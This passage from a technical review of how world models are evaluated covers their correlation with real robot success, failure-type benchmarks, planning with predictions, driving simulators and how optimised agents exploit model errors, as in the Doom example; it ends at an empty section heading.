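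| World model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ProWorld without simulated failures | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The simulated failures hardly changed the correlation, but they made the predicted success rates more accurate. With x as the real rate in percent, the line fitted to ProWorld's predictions was 0.76x + 18.41 without the failures and 0.82x + 10.53 with them. For a policy with a real success rate of 10%, the predicted rate falls from about 26% to about 19%, which is still nearly twice the real rate. On the fitted line, the final model overestimates policies with real success rates below about 59% and underestimates those above it.

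The real rates are uncertain, with a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, because they come from 200 trials, or about 17 for each combination of policy and task. Even if the twelve combinations were independent, the 95% interval for ProWorld's correlation would run from about 0.83 to 0.99, and Ctrl-World's from about −0.30 to 0.76. ProWorld's lead over Ctrl-World is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it may be partly due to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings of the same robot and tasks, and mention no such step for the other two models.

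### Failing for the right reasons

Two policies can have the same success rate and need different repairs. One drops apples, while the other reaches for leaves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, test whether a world model reproduces the way a policy fails as well as how often. The benchmark, from October, covers three settings:

| Setting | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference trials |
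|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, simulated two-armed robot | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIBERO, simulated single arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| G1, real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 |

The researchers fine-tuned seven world models on expert data from RoboTwin, and six of them on data from the other two settings. Each policy then ran inside each model from the starting scenes of the reference trials. Two model judges labeled each generated trial a success or a failure, and an expert settled their disagreements. Two experts recorded the reason for each failure and the stage of the task where it occurred.

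The benchmark divides failures into two types. In a planning failure, the policy chooses the wrong target or does things in the wrong order, such as trying to put soap in a drawer it hasn't opened. In an execution failure, it chooses the right step but misses, drops or misplaces the object. The benchmark calculates the percentage of all trials, including successes, that end in each type of failure. It then takes the difference between the model and the reference environment for each type and averages the two to get the error. Suppose a policy has 10% planning failures and 30% execution failures in the reference environment, and the model reverses the two. The success rate is 60% in both, but the error is 20 percentage points.

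For stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing, the benchmark adds up the differences instead of averaging them, so the error can range from 0 to 2. It also calculates correlations across policies for each type and stage of failure, which show whether the model can be used to identify the policy most prone to a given problem.

Zhang and colleagues also ran all the policies a second time in the two simulators, from the same starting scenes. Comparing the two sets of reference trials shows how well a perfect simulator could be expected to score. On RoboTwin, the results were:

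| Measure | Best world model | Repeated reference trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Error in types of failure | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of types of failure | 0.402 | 0.814 |
| Error in stages of failure | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| Correlation of stages of failure | 0.095 | 0.903 |

DW05 had the highest correlation for success rates, but its correlation for stages was only 0.052. No other model exceeded 0.26 for success rates, and DreamDojo's correlation was −0.307, meaning it tended to rate worse policies higher. When Zhang and colleagues extended 3,500 failed trials, only 17 succeeded, so short time limits caused few of the failures.

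In one task, the robot has to arrange blocks by size. In real trials, one policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block and 16% of the time while placing a block. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on these predictions would work on placing, even though the policy failed more often at grasping.

The frequency errors rise both when a model gives the wrong explanation for failures and when it predicts too many failures of the right kind. In a LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a soup can in 18%, 36% and 26% of trials. DreamDojo predicted 100%, 100% and 98%. It identified the right stage for all three policies, but its frequency error was very large.

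Results on the real humanoid were uneven. The model A2World had correlations of 0.51 for types and 0.47 for stages when the robot swept up rubbish, but −0.21 and 0.05 when it collected clothes. The humanoid had no repeated trials, so it is unclear how much of this difference is noise.

### Where success turns into failure

The last part of WorldFailBench looks for failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene makes a policy much less reliable. In each simulator, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 points.

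When pairs are picked for their large differences, some of those differences will be large by luck, so the researchers fixed the list and then remeasured the reference success rates with new random seeds. They ran each world model ten times per condition and checked whether success changed in the right direction, and by how much.

On RoboTwin, the best model for each kind of change correctly predicted the direction in which a policy's success would move in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeated reference trials gave the correct direction in 95% to 100% of cases. Even the best models were wrong about how much success changed by 46 to 50 points on average. When one bottle was turned by another 20 degrees, a policy's real success fell from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20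 points.

The seven models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). They therefore make policies look less sensitive to their surroundings than they are. But the percentage is high partly because of the test design. When the real rate falls from 100% to zero, any error in the size of the change has to be an understatement. The 420 comparisons are also not independent, because they share the same 60 pairs.

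A model can also understate a change by being too pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, turning a book by another 10 degrees lowered the actual success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% success in both positions. For any kind of change, the models correctly predicted the direction of the effect on success in at most 17.5% of LIBERO cases.

### Why the correlations differ so much

The highest correlation among these studies comes from Jeon, Ye and colleagues, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*. They ran eight general-purpose policies through 4,188 simulated trials and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The studies correlate different things:

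| Study | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies, each with one overall score | 0.989 |
| ProWorld | Twelve combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| Veo simulator | One policy under several changes of scene | 0.86 |
| WorldFailBench, best model | Five policies within a task, averaged over tasks | 0.597 |

Combining tasks can raise the correlation a great deal, because a world model may predict which tasks are hard without predicting which policy is better. In this example, the model prefers the wrong policy on both tasks:

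| | Policy A, real | Policy B, real | Policy A, model | Policy B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard task | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The correlation over the four combinations is still 0.96. ProWorld's 0.95 may be partly due to this effect, which WorldFailBench excludes by comparing policies only within a task. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's test with three policies on 17 tasks and calculated a correlation across tasks for each policy and another across all 51 policy-task combinations. The per-policy correlations measure only whether a model can identify the hard tasks, and the combined correlation mixes task difficulty with policy quality.

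The spread of the policies matters as well. It is easy to tell a half-trained policy from a finished one, and studies that include early versions, such as the test of the Interactive World Simulator by Wang and colleagues, have an easier job than those that compare several good policies. When policies are close, chance can swamp the differences. If the true success rates have sample variance V, and each policy gets N trials in reality and N in a perfect world model, the expected correlation is roughly

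V / (V + average of p(1 − p)/N)

where p is a policy's true success rate. For four policies, this gives:

| True success rates | 10 trials each | 50 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 42.5%, 47.5%, 52.5%, 57.5% | 0.14 | 0.46 |

A perfect model could thus score worse on the second group than a mediocre one on the first. In WorldFailBench, repeated trials had a correlation of 0.942, which shows that the differences between the policies were large enough to measure. Neither chance nor a narrow spread can therefore explain most of the models' low scores.

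Tuning a world model to the test can also help. DW05 started from a version already adapted to RoboTwin, and on that benchmark it and one other model received the first few recorded actions of each trial. These advantages may explain part of DW05's lead, since it did poorly on the failure measures in LIBERO. But tuning alone is not enough, because all the models in WorldFailBench had 60,000 steps of it. The content of the extra data may matter more. ProWorld's training included failures and recordings of policies in action, while the models in WorldFailBench learned from expert data.

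A good result for tuned models may not carry over to new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Policies trained inside the model are especially likely to exploit its errors.

Judges add errors of their own, though some of these do little harm to a ranking. If a judge passes a share f of failures and rejects a share m of successes, a policy with success rate p gets an expected score of

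f + (1 − f − m)p

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, success rates of 20% and 80% become 34% and 76%. Both rates are wrong, but their order and the straight-line relation are preserved. The ranking becomes less reliable when f or m differs between policies. For example, a policy that often leaves apples on the rim of the crate may be wrongly passed more often than one that never picks them up.

Like WorldGym, *World-Gymnast* (2026) collects five judgements of each rollout and uses the majority verdict. This reduces random errors but not those that the judge makes every time. In WorldGym's released code, the judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40, so it can miss anything that happens in between. WorldFailBench's judges count a trial as a success as soon as the finished state appears, even if it is later undone, so an apple that flickers into the crate could count as picked.

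## Planning and acting with a world model

Scoring policies inside a world model shows whether the model can rank existing policies. A more demanding test uses the model's predictions to choose a robot's actions, then counts how often the robot succeeds in the reference environment. This success rate measures the benefit a user wants from the model, but it also depends on the rest of the system, especially the planner.

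### One round of planning

Suppose the apple picker's gripper is in front of a fruit. Each round of planning has five steps:

1. *Propose.* A proposal policy suggests several action sequences, such as a straight pull, a twist and an approach from the left.
2. *Predict.* The world model predicts the images or latent states that would follow each sequence.
3. *Score.* A scoring function rates each predicted outcome against the goal, and the planner picks the sequence with the highest score.
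4. *Act.* The arm executes that sequence, or only its first few commands.
5. *Observe.* The camera takes a new image, and the next round starts from there.

If A⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th proposed sequence, Ô⁽ᵐ⁾ its predicted outcome, o the current observation and g the goal, the planner picks

m* = argmax S(A⁽ᵐ⁾, Ô⁽ᵐ⁾ | o, g)

Frequent replanning limits drift. If the predicted gripper position drifts from the true one by a millimetre per step and the arm executes ten commands per round, the error reaches a centimetre before the planner starts again from a new image. But the planner chooses the sequence by its predicted end state, thirty steps ahead, where the error is three centimetres.

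The proposals can come from a trained policy, a simple rule or a search. A common search, the cross-entropy method, draws many random action sequences, keeps the few that score best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats.

### Four tasks with and without a world model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, ran this loop in simulators on four kinds of task:

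- *Recognition.* The agent moves around to identify a marked object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle (551 episodes).
- *Navigation.* The agent has to reach the place where a given photograph was taken (144 episodes).
- *Question answering.* The agent explores a building to answer questions such as how many cushions are on the sofa (184 questions).
- *Manipulation.* A robot arm performs four tasks, such as sliding a block onto a target (50 episodes each).

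They compared two image generators (PathDreamer and SE3DS), the navigation model NWM, and seven video generators, though not every model on every task. They also gave five of the video generators further training on simulator recordings labelled with actions. With a vision-language model as the base agent, the results were:

| Task | No world model | Best model without further training | Best model with further training |
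|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 50.3% | 64.8% (Runway Gen4) | 62.6% (Wan 2.1) |
| Navigation | 35.4% | 43.1% (Wan 2.2) | 46.5% (Wan 2.2) |
| Question answering (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 (Wan 2.2) | 48.6 (LTX-Video) |
| Manipulation | 44.5% | 44.5% (two models tied) | 46.5% (SVD) |

The benefit was largest in recognition and navigation, where actions mostly change the view. In manipulation, the best model added four successes in 200 episodes, and three of the five models without further training lowered the total by one. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all four tasks, which overstates the manipulation results. The table slightly overstates the benefit of world models because it shows the best of several models in each case. In recognition and question answering, the agent also used predicted views as evidence for its answer, so the gains there do not come only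 from better actions.

Good-looking video did not guarantee success. In the recognition task, success rose with controllability, which Zhang and colleagues define as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted and real images. This measures how accurate the model is for the actions the tester supplies, and does not compare the effects of different actions. The recognition result also provides little evidence about contact with objects, since the task mostly requires the model to move the camera correctly.

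Increasing the action-labelled training data from 400 to 80,000 examples raised recognition success from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan 2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more of this training helps more than switching to a newer video generator. Wan 2.2 had learned from much more web video than Wan 2.1, but after the action-labelled training it did no better in recognition. However, Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes text instructions, had the highest recognition score without any such training, and a smaller version of Wan 2.2 gained less than one point in recognition from the training and nothing in navigation.

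More computation during planning also helped. The agent's recognition success was 50.3% without a world model. With the further-trained SVD, it was 53.4% at an average of 3 predictions per episode and 61.0% at 11. A fair comparison of two world models therefore has to allow both the same number of predictions.

### Perceptual scores and usefulness

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a video score predicts a model's usefulness. It tested 14 models on videos of a simulated two-armed robot and averaged 16 measures, including image quality, smooth motion and depth accuracy, into one score. The score's correlation was 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the model's videos, and 0.360 with success in planning.

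The last two correlations are very uncertain because they cover only six models and two tasks. With one data point per model, the 95% interval for the planning correlation would run from about −0.64 to 0.91. The six models also exclude Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two commercial generators with the best visual scores. The results fit a weak link between video quality and planning, but they don't rule out a strong one.

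In this test, planning means generating a video of the task rather than choosing among proposed actions. The world model generates the video from an image and an instruction. An inverse dynamics model then works out the actions that would produce that video, and the simulated robot executes them. A model that always generates videos of success may be helpful here, as long as the robot can carry out the movements shown. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could identify a bad action.

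The resulting planners did worse than π0.5, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. The best planner at adjusting a bottle succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 77% for π0.5. A different planner was best at pressing a bell, succeeding in 35%, compared with 66% for π0.5.

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added tests on a real robot and found only a weak relation between success in the simulator and success in reality. CogVideoX succeeded in just 8% and 16% of trials on the two simulated planning tasks, but in five of ten trials at wiping a real table, the best result of six models. With so few trials, its true success rate on the real task could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

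### Reproducing LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel is a small latent world model. In its simplest test, TwoRoom, a dot has to reach a goal in an arena with two rooms joined by a door. Its developers reported success on about 87% of goals. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the model from the paper and code and trained it four times, for about six dollars each time. Singh also tested the developers' released checkpoint (the model's saved trained weights).

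The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 30 rounds of 300 action sequences, so one plan takes 9,000 rollouts. Each plan covers 25 steps, and the agent executes all of them before it plans again.

The developers had published two conflicting test protocols. In the settings released with the code, the goal is the position a recorded agent reached 25 frames later, and the planner has 50 steps to get there. The paper's appendix specifies 100 frames and 150 steps. The developers' checkpoint reached 42 of 50 goals (84%) under the first protocol and 7 of 50 (14%) under the second, so only the first reproduces the reported result. In a third version, Singh kept the first protocol's 50 episodes but made the goal the target the recorded agent had been trying to reach. Success fell from 84% to 8%, even though the planner had three times as many steps.

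The recordings help explain why the second protocol is so hard. None is longer than 101 frames, so only the 6,056 that ran to this limit can supply a goal exactly 100 frames ahead. In all but 91 of those, the recorded agent had failed to reach its target. A simple program that knew the dot's position and steered it through the door reached all 220 goals in a sample, so the goals are still reachable. The appendix might instead mean that goals are *up to* 100 frames away, which Singh did not test.

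Singh then compared three checkpoints. The table gives their one-step error relative to a prediction that nothing moves, which would score 1:

| Checkpoint | One-step error | 25 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
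| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as one-step error fell for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best planner for distant goals, an example of objective mismatch. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished on average 117 and 123 units from distant goals, farther than random actions did (111 units). They tended to overshoot, so extra time helped them little.

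The evidence is stronger for the reversal than for the expected order. With 50 episodes per test, the earlier model's lead on distant goals is far too large to be due to chance. For near goals, the corrected model's leads over the other two are not statistically significant, and three models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six.

Whether accuracy caused the reversal is less clear. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this. The earlier model also took one past frame as input instead of three, and was trained with a different learning rate, loss weighting and data preparation method. The planner may contribute too, since it plans only 25 steps ahead and a distant goal may take more steps to reach.

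Choosing a model by one-step error would have selected the corrected model, which came second of the three for distant goals, far behind the first. Singh incorrectly writes that it would have selected the worst. All the results come from one simple task and a single training run per model, so they show that one-step error can mislead, but not how often it does.

Several mistakes produced believable but wrong numbers. When Singh first tested the developers' checkpoint, the actions were at the wrong scale, yet the checkpoint scored 46% and every automatic check passed. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of the arena that looked almost identical to the original. The planners did worse than random there, although a probe could still read the dot's position almost perfectly from real images.

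To catch the second mistake, Singh now measures how far the latent states of test images are from those of training images. The median distance was 61 for images from the simplified copy and 0.01 for images from the real arena. The latent states of neighbouring training images are typically 2.4 apart.

A planning result may apply to only one checkpoint, even when the experiment is carefully designed. Singh planned a comparison between goals in the same room and goals in the other room, matched by distance, and fixed the list of episodes in advance. The earlier model did 39 percentage points better on same-room goals. After a correction to the scale of its actions, the difference was 13 points. The corrected model did 6 points worse on same-room goals, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

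### Acting on predictions alone

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, removes the planner. It uses a trained policy that stays fixed throughout. The policy first acts in the real environment in the usual way and earns an average return R₁. In a second run, called a coupled rollout, the policy sees only the world model's predictions, while its actions still take effect in reality. ("Real" here means the reference environment, which is a game or simulator.) At each step:

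- the policy chooses an action from the predicted image;
- the real environment carries out the action and gives the reward;
- the world model receives the same action and predicts the next image.

If the average real return in the second run is R₂, the score is

return retention = R₂/R₁

Suppose the apple picker normally collects 20 apples an hour, but only 15 when its policy receives predicted images. Its retention is 15/20, or 0.75. If the model predicts a successful grasp when the real gripper has missed, the policy moves the empty gripper to the crate and delivers no apple. Ordinary policy scoring would count that grasp as a success.

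To allow for random outcomes, the benchmark re-anchors the model at fixed intervals by giving it the real observations up to that point. The policy still receives only the model's predictions. The benchmark records how much each update reduces the error and when the predicted and real trajectories separate.

The method needs one prediction per step, whereas Reka estimates that a sampling planner needs about 10,000 rollouts per decision. It works with video generators that produce only images, because it doesn't need to score latent states. The benchmark has 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks. For each task, Reka fixes the policy, the number of episodes and the range for normalising returns. Without normalisation, a ratio of returns can be meaningless. If every step subtracts a point and the return falls from −80 to −160, the ratio is 2 even though the policy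 did worse.

Retention can also miss model errors. If a task requires nearly the same movements every time, a policy may succeed even when the model's images are badly wrong. A useful baseline would show the policy the last real image until the next update. The test covers only actions that the fixed policy chooses. A planner considers many others, and the model could be wrong about all of them. Reka's announcement gives no scores for world models, so it is still unclear how well retention separates good models from bad ones.

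### Planner, reward model and budget

In World-in-World, the same world model helped some agents much more than others. In manipulation, SVD with further training raised a vision-language model's success rate by 2 percentage points and a 3D diffusion policy's from 24.0% to 44.7%. In navigation, a simple rule-based agent reached 22.9% with the best world model tested with it, while the vision-language model reached 35.4% without one.

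One reason is that a world model can only choose among the plans it receives. If M proposals each succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If each of five proposals independently has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding, a perfect model could raise success from 30% to 83% by choosing one that works. With p = 0.05, the increase would be only from 5% to 23%. If all five proposals were the same, the model couldn't help.

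When an inverse dynamics model or another decoder turns predictions into actions, its errors also lower the world model's score. Jin and colleagues gave such a decoder the true future images for the bottle task, and it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with the images in the wrong order. So the decoder uses the future images, but even with perfect predictions it would fail in about a third of trials. Six world models scored 1–12% as planners on this task, so if the set-ups match, the robot would have done better without their predictions.

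The choice of reward model can also change how world models compare. Jin and colleagues trained policies inside seven world models, then measured their success at pressing a bell in the original simulator. The policy trained in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 beat the one trained in OpenSora by 11 points when the reward model had been trained on simulator data, but trailed it by 1 point when a general vision-language model gave the rewards. The top world model on each of the two tasks stayed the same under all three reward models they tried. However, each score comes from one training run, and they used the evaluation episodes to choose which checkpoint to report, which inflates the results.

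Equal training budgets are hard to define. Jin and colleagues gave every world model the same number of training iterations, but one iteration took from 7.8 to 28.8 minutes, depending on the model. Equal computing time would have given the faster models more iterations.

### World models against direct policies

None of these comparisons shows whether a robot should use a world model at all. Testing that would require comparing a policy that plans with a world model against a direct policy on the same tasks. In *WorldArena*, π0.5 easily beat the world-model planners, but the systems differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to prediction.

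In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for such comparisons in 160 benchmarks from 2017 to 2026. They found that 138 made no comparison between the two kinds of policy, 11 made a partial one, and 11 made an explicit one, meaning that the benchmark ran both kinds itself under one protocol and reported the results side by side. Only four benchmarks turned a world model's predictions into actions and scored the outcome. All four, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Shang and colleagues, count as partial comparisons.

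Even 11 may be too many, because at least five of the explicit cases, including CoPhy and ACRE, don't meet the survey's definition. They test reasoning or prediction without a policy acting, and the survey itself classifies them as open-loop.

Jena and colleagues propose running both kinds of policy in the same closed loop and reporting

advantage = success with the world model − success of the direct policy

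separately for each ability, such as remembering hidden objects or completing long tasks. Prediction might help with these and make no difference to a simple grasp. The two policies would also need comparable training data and computing time. Otherwise, a world-model policy that spends ten times as long on each decision could win because of the extra computation, which the direct policy might have used to sample several actions and choose the most common one.

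## Stress tests with unfamiliar conditions, optimisers and attackers

A world model can do well on every test that uses recorded data and still contain a serious error. Testers use stress tests to find such errors. They can run the model in conditions unlike its training data, have an optimiser search for behaviour that the model overrates, or tamper with the model's inputs or training data as an attacker would.

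### Changing conditions step by step

In a shift test, the tester changes one condition in small steps and keeps the others fixed. At each step, the same policy runs in the model and in the reference environment. Suppose the orchard gets darker while the apple picker works:

| Light, compared with noon | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
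| Predicted success rate | 82% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| Error, in points | 2 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 58 |

The model starts to fail somewhere between 60% and 40% light, so the tester would try 50% next. The test checks whether the model predicts the real success rate correctly, so a fall in that rate does not count against the model by itself. The model would have passed in the darkest condition if it had predicted 20% success there.

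Testers can shift objects, layouts and weather in the same way, as WorldFailBench's boundary tests do for an object's position, angle and size. Changing one condition at a time can miss errors that occur only when two change together. For example, a model may predict accurately for wet fruit in daylight and dry fruit at dusk, but not for wet fruit at dusk. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, far too many to try on a real robot.

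Changing the policy also shifts the conditions under which a world model is tested. Yu and colleagues recommend testing with four kinds of policy: those that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, those that behave unlike the data, and those optimised inside the model. *GroundedDream* shows why the fixed set should include weak policies. It tested several training checkpoints of one robot policy on three simulated tasks. Ctrl-World and a model without the paper's alignment training both overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints, which made the checkpoints look closer in performance than they were.

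### Rare scenes in driving

Self-driving cars need tests in conditions that almost never occur. In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3. It generates scenes such as a tornado, an elephant in the road, or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its output includes lidar, the laser distance measurements that the cars use alongside cameras. Engineers can change the car's actions and the scene's layout, and they can use text to change conditions such as the weather.

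Such scenes are hard to validate because there may be no recording to compare them with. A developer could withhold recordings of some rare condition, such as heavy snow, and check the model's predictions against them, but success with snow would not show that the model simulates tornadoes accurately. A developer could also stage part of the scene, for example by putting an elephant-sized dummy on a test track to see whether the car brakes as it did in the simulation. Waymo does not appear to have published a comparison of this kind.

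There is more evidence for ordinary traffic. *WorldLens*, a benchmark from the 2026 CVPR conference, tests driving world models on image generation, 3D reconstruction, action-following, usefulness for tasks such as object detection, and human preference. In one test, a classifier rates how real each generated vehicle and pedestrian looks. OpenDWM scored highest of six models, at 36.3%, compared with an empirical maximum of 60.2%. In another test, which measures whether an object keeps its appearance from frame to frame, OpenDWM scored 83.1%, almost equal to the maximum of 83.3%. An unrealistic car can still score well on the second test if it looks the same in every frame. The classifier in the first test is an imperfect measure of realism, since even the maximum score is far below 100%.

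In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) catalogued faults in generated scenes. A car suddenly appeared from behind a truck, traffic lights floated in the air, and a truck crossed a junction where the signal changed inconsistently from red to green. They used model judges to score six scene generators from 1 to 4 on visual quality, consistency over time, agreement with the prompt, physics and, for driving scenes, traffic rules. The averages ranged from 2.3 for Vista to 2.7 for MagicDriveDiT. They attribute the gap between these averages and 4 to a lack of realism, but they report no scores for real footage, so part of the gap may come from the judges.

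The review also covers systems that produce control actions. In a simulator, cars driven by copies of the model MILE collided with one another, and one crossed into the oncoming lane. Most of the robot systems in the review are policies rather than world models, but their results show how a small shift can change a ranking. On familiar tasks, the policy Octo moved the correct object in 47.9% of trials and RT-1-X in 16.5%. With new instructions, such as putting a cube to the right of a plate instead of on it, Octo fell to 16% and RT-1-X rose to 29.3%. However, Octo completed the new task in none of its 75 trials and RT-1-X in only three, all with the same instruction.

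### What the UN rules ask of simulators

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". Manufacturers must also support their safety case with track tests and real-world trials, and monitor the vehicles after release.

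The rules seem to leave much of the argument about credibility to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global technical regulation, describes an approach based on "safety assurance" rather than explicit performance metrics. A proposed amendment of 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a world model, a manufacturer might report that the developer had validated it for rain and darkness but not for snow.

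Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that validation should come before use, because an error in a learned environment can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it. It ties the requirement to the intended use instead of the type of model. The same generator would then need much less evidence to make film scenes than to help approve a car.

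### An agent that put out the fireballs

An optimiser can find errors that a human tester would not think to look for. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside their learned version of *Doom*, it found two tricks that did not work in the real game. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and if a fireball did begin to form, the agent could sometimes move so that the fireball disappeared.

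The set-up made such tricks easy to find. The model had learned from 10,000 games played at random, which included little skilled play. The agent also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The model draws each next state from a blend of possible outcomes, and a setting known as the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic and never switched to the outcome in which a monster fires. The table gives the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100, by agents trained at each temperature:

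| Temperature | In the model | In the real game | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The first two agents were nearly perfect in the model but no better than random play in the real game, where random play scored 210. At higher temperatures, the monsters fired, and tricks that depended on an exact response from the model became less reliable. But too much randomness made the model too hard for agents to learn from. The gap was closest to zero at 1.30, but that agent survived for much less time in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, so a small gap does not mean that the policy is good. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature.

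### Reading an exploitability gap

The gap is easier to interpret if the tester also measures the policy before optimisation. Suppose the apple picker's policy collects the following number of apples per hour:

| | In the model | In reality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| After optimisation | 27 | 15 | 12 |

The exploitability gap is 27 − 15 = 12 apples an hour. The model already overestimated the original policy's yield by 2, so optimisation added 10. The model predicted an improvement of 11 apples an hour, but the actual improvement was 1.

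A gap can appear even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose ten policies all succeed 50% of the time in reality, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimate will score about 58% on average, a gap of 8 points. With a hundred such policies, the expected gap grows to between 12 and 13 points, although the model is no less accurate.

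A gap also does not prove that the model ranks policies incorrectly. A model that added five apples to every policy's total would have a gap of five but would still rank the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is better in reality.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. At any policy, one direction of small change most improves the real return, and one most improves the return in the model. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change there raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality. If they match at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly. So any model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, provided that returns vary at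 all. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, the limit on the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

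For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. To extend the horizon to 100 steps with the same ε, δ would have to fall to about 0.0001. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, and they don't establish whether an optimiser would find a reversal or how much harm the reversal would do.

### Measured gaps and their causes

To measure exploitation directly, Yu and colleagues propose searching for the actions that score highest under the model and executing a safe subset of them in reality. This method cannot measure the gap between predicted and real outcomes for unsafe actions, such as a swipe that might wreck the arm, because they would never be executed.

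World models can overstate an agent's results by a large margin. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DIAMOND, a diffusion-based world model, on 48 runs of *Pong*, where returns range from −21 to 21. DIAMOND overstated the return by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000. LeWorldModel predicted success in 21 of 23 failed attempts to move a cube. These errors count as exploitability gaps only if the policies had been optimised inside the models. Otherwise they are ordinary prediction errors that happen to favour the agent.

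The gap between predicted and real returns can also be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between them on a simulated two-link pendulum, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. This was probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. MBPO, which also uses short rollouts, likewise showed little sign of exploiting model errors.

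After finding a gap, a tester needs to find which errors caused it. Li and colleagues build hybrid rollouts that use the model's transitions at some steps and real ones at others. They give each step a share of the gap based on its average effect across different combinations of the other steps. To avoid trying every combination, they divide the rollout into blocks, discard those with almost no effect, and keep dividing the rest.

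A controlled test used an ordinary *Pong* simulator as the world model and a version with random screen blackouts as reality. The 15 blackouts reduced the agent's return from 21 to 15. Only two contributed to the drop, and the first of these occurred 64 steps before the agent lost a point. For DIAMOND, the method corrected all 14 rollouts that had a gap after 100 steps by replacing an average of 2.7 predicted transitions with real ones. Choosing the transitions with the largest image errors took an average of 6.0 replacements. The method could miss two errors that cancel each other out within a block, because the block would appear harmless.

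### Penalties for uncertainty

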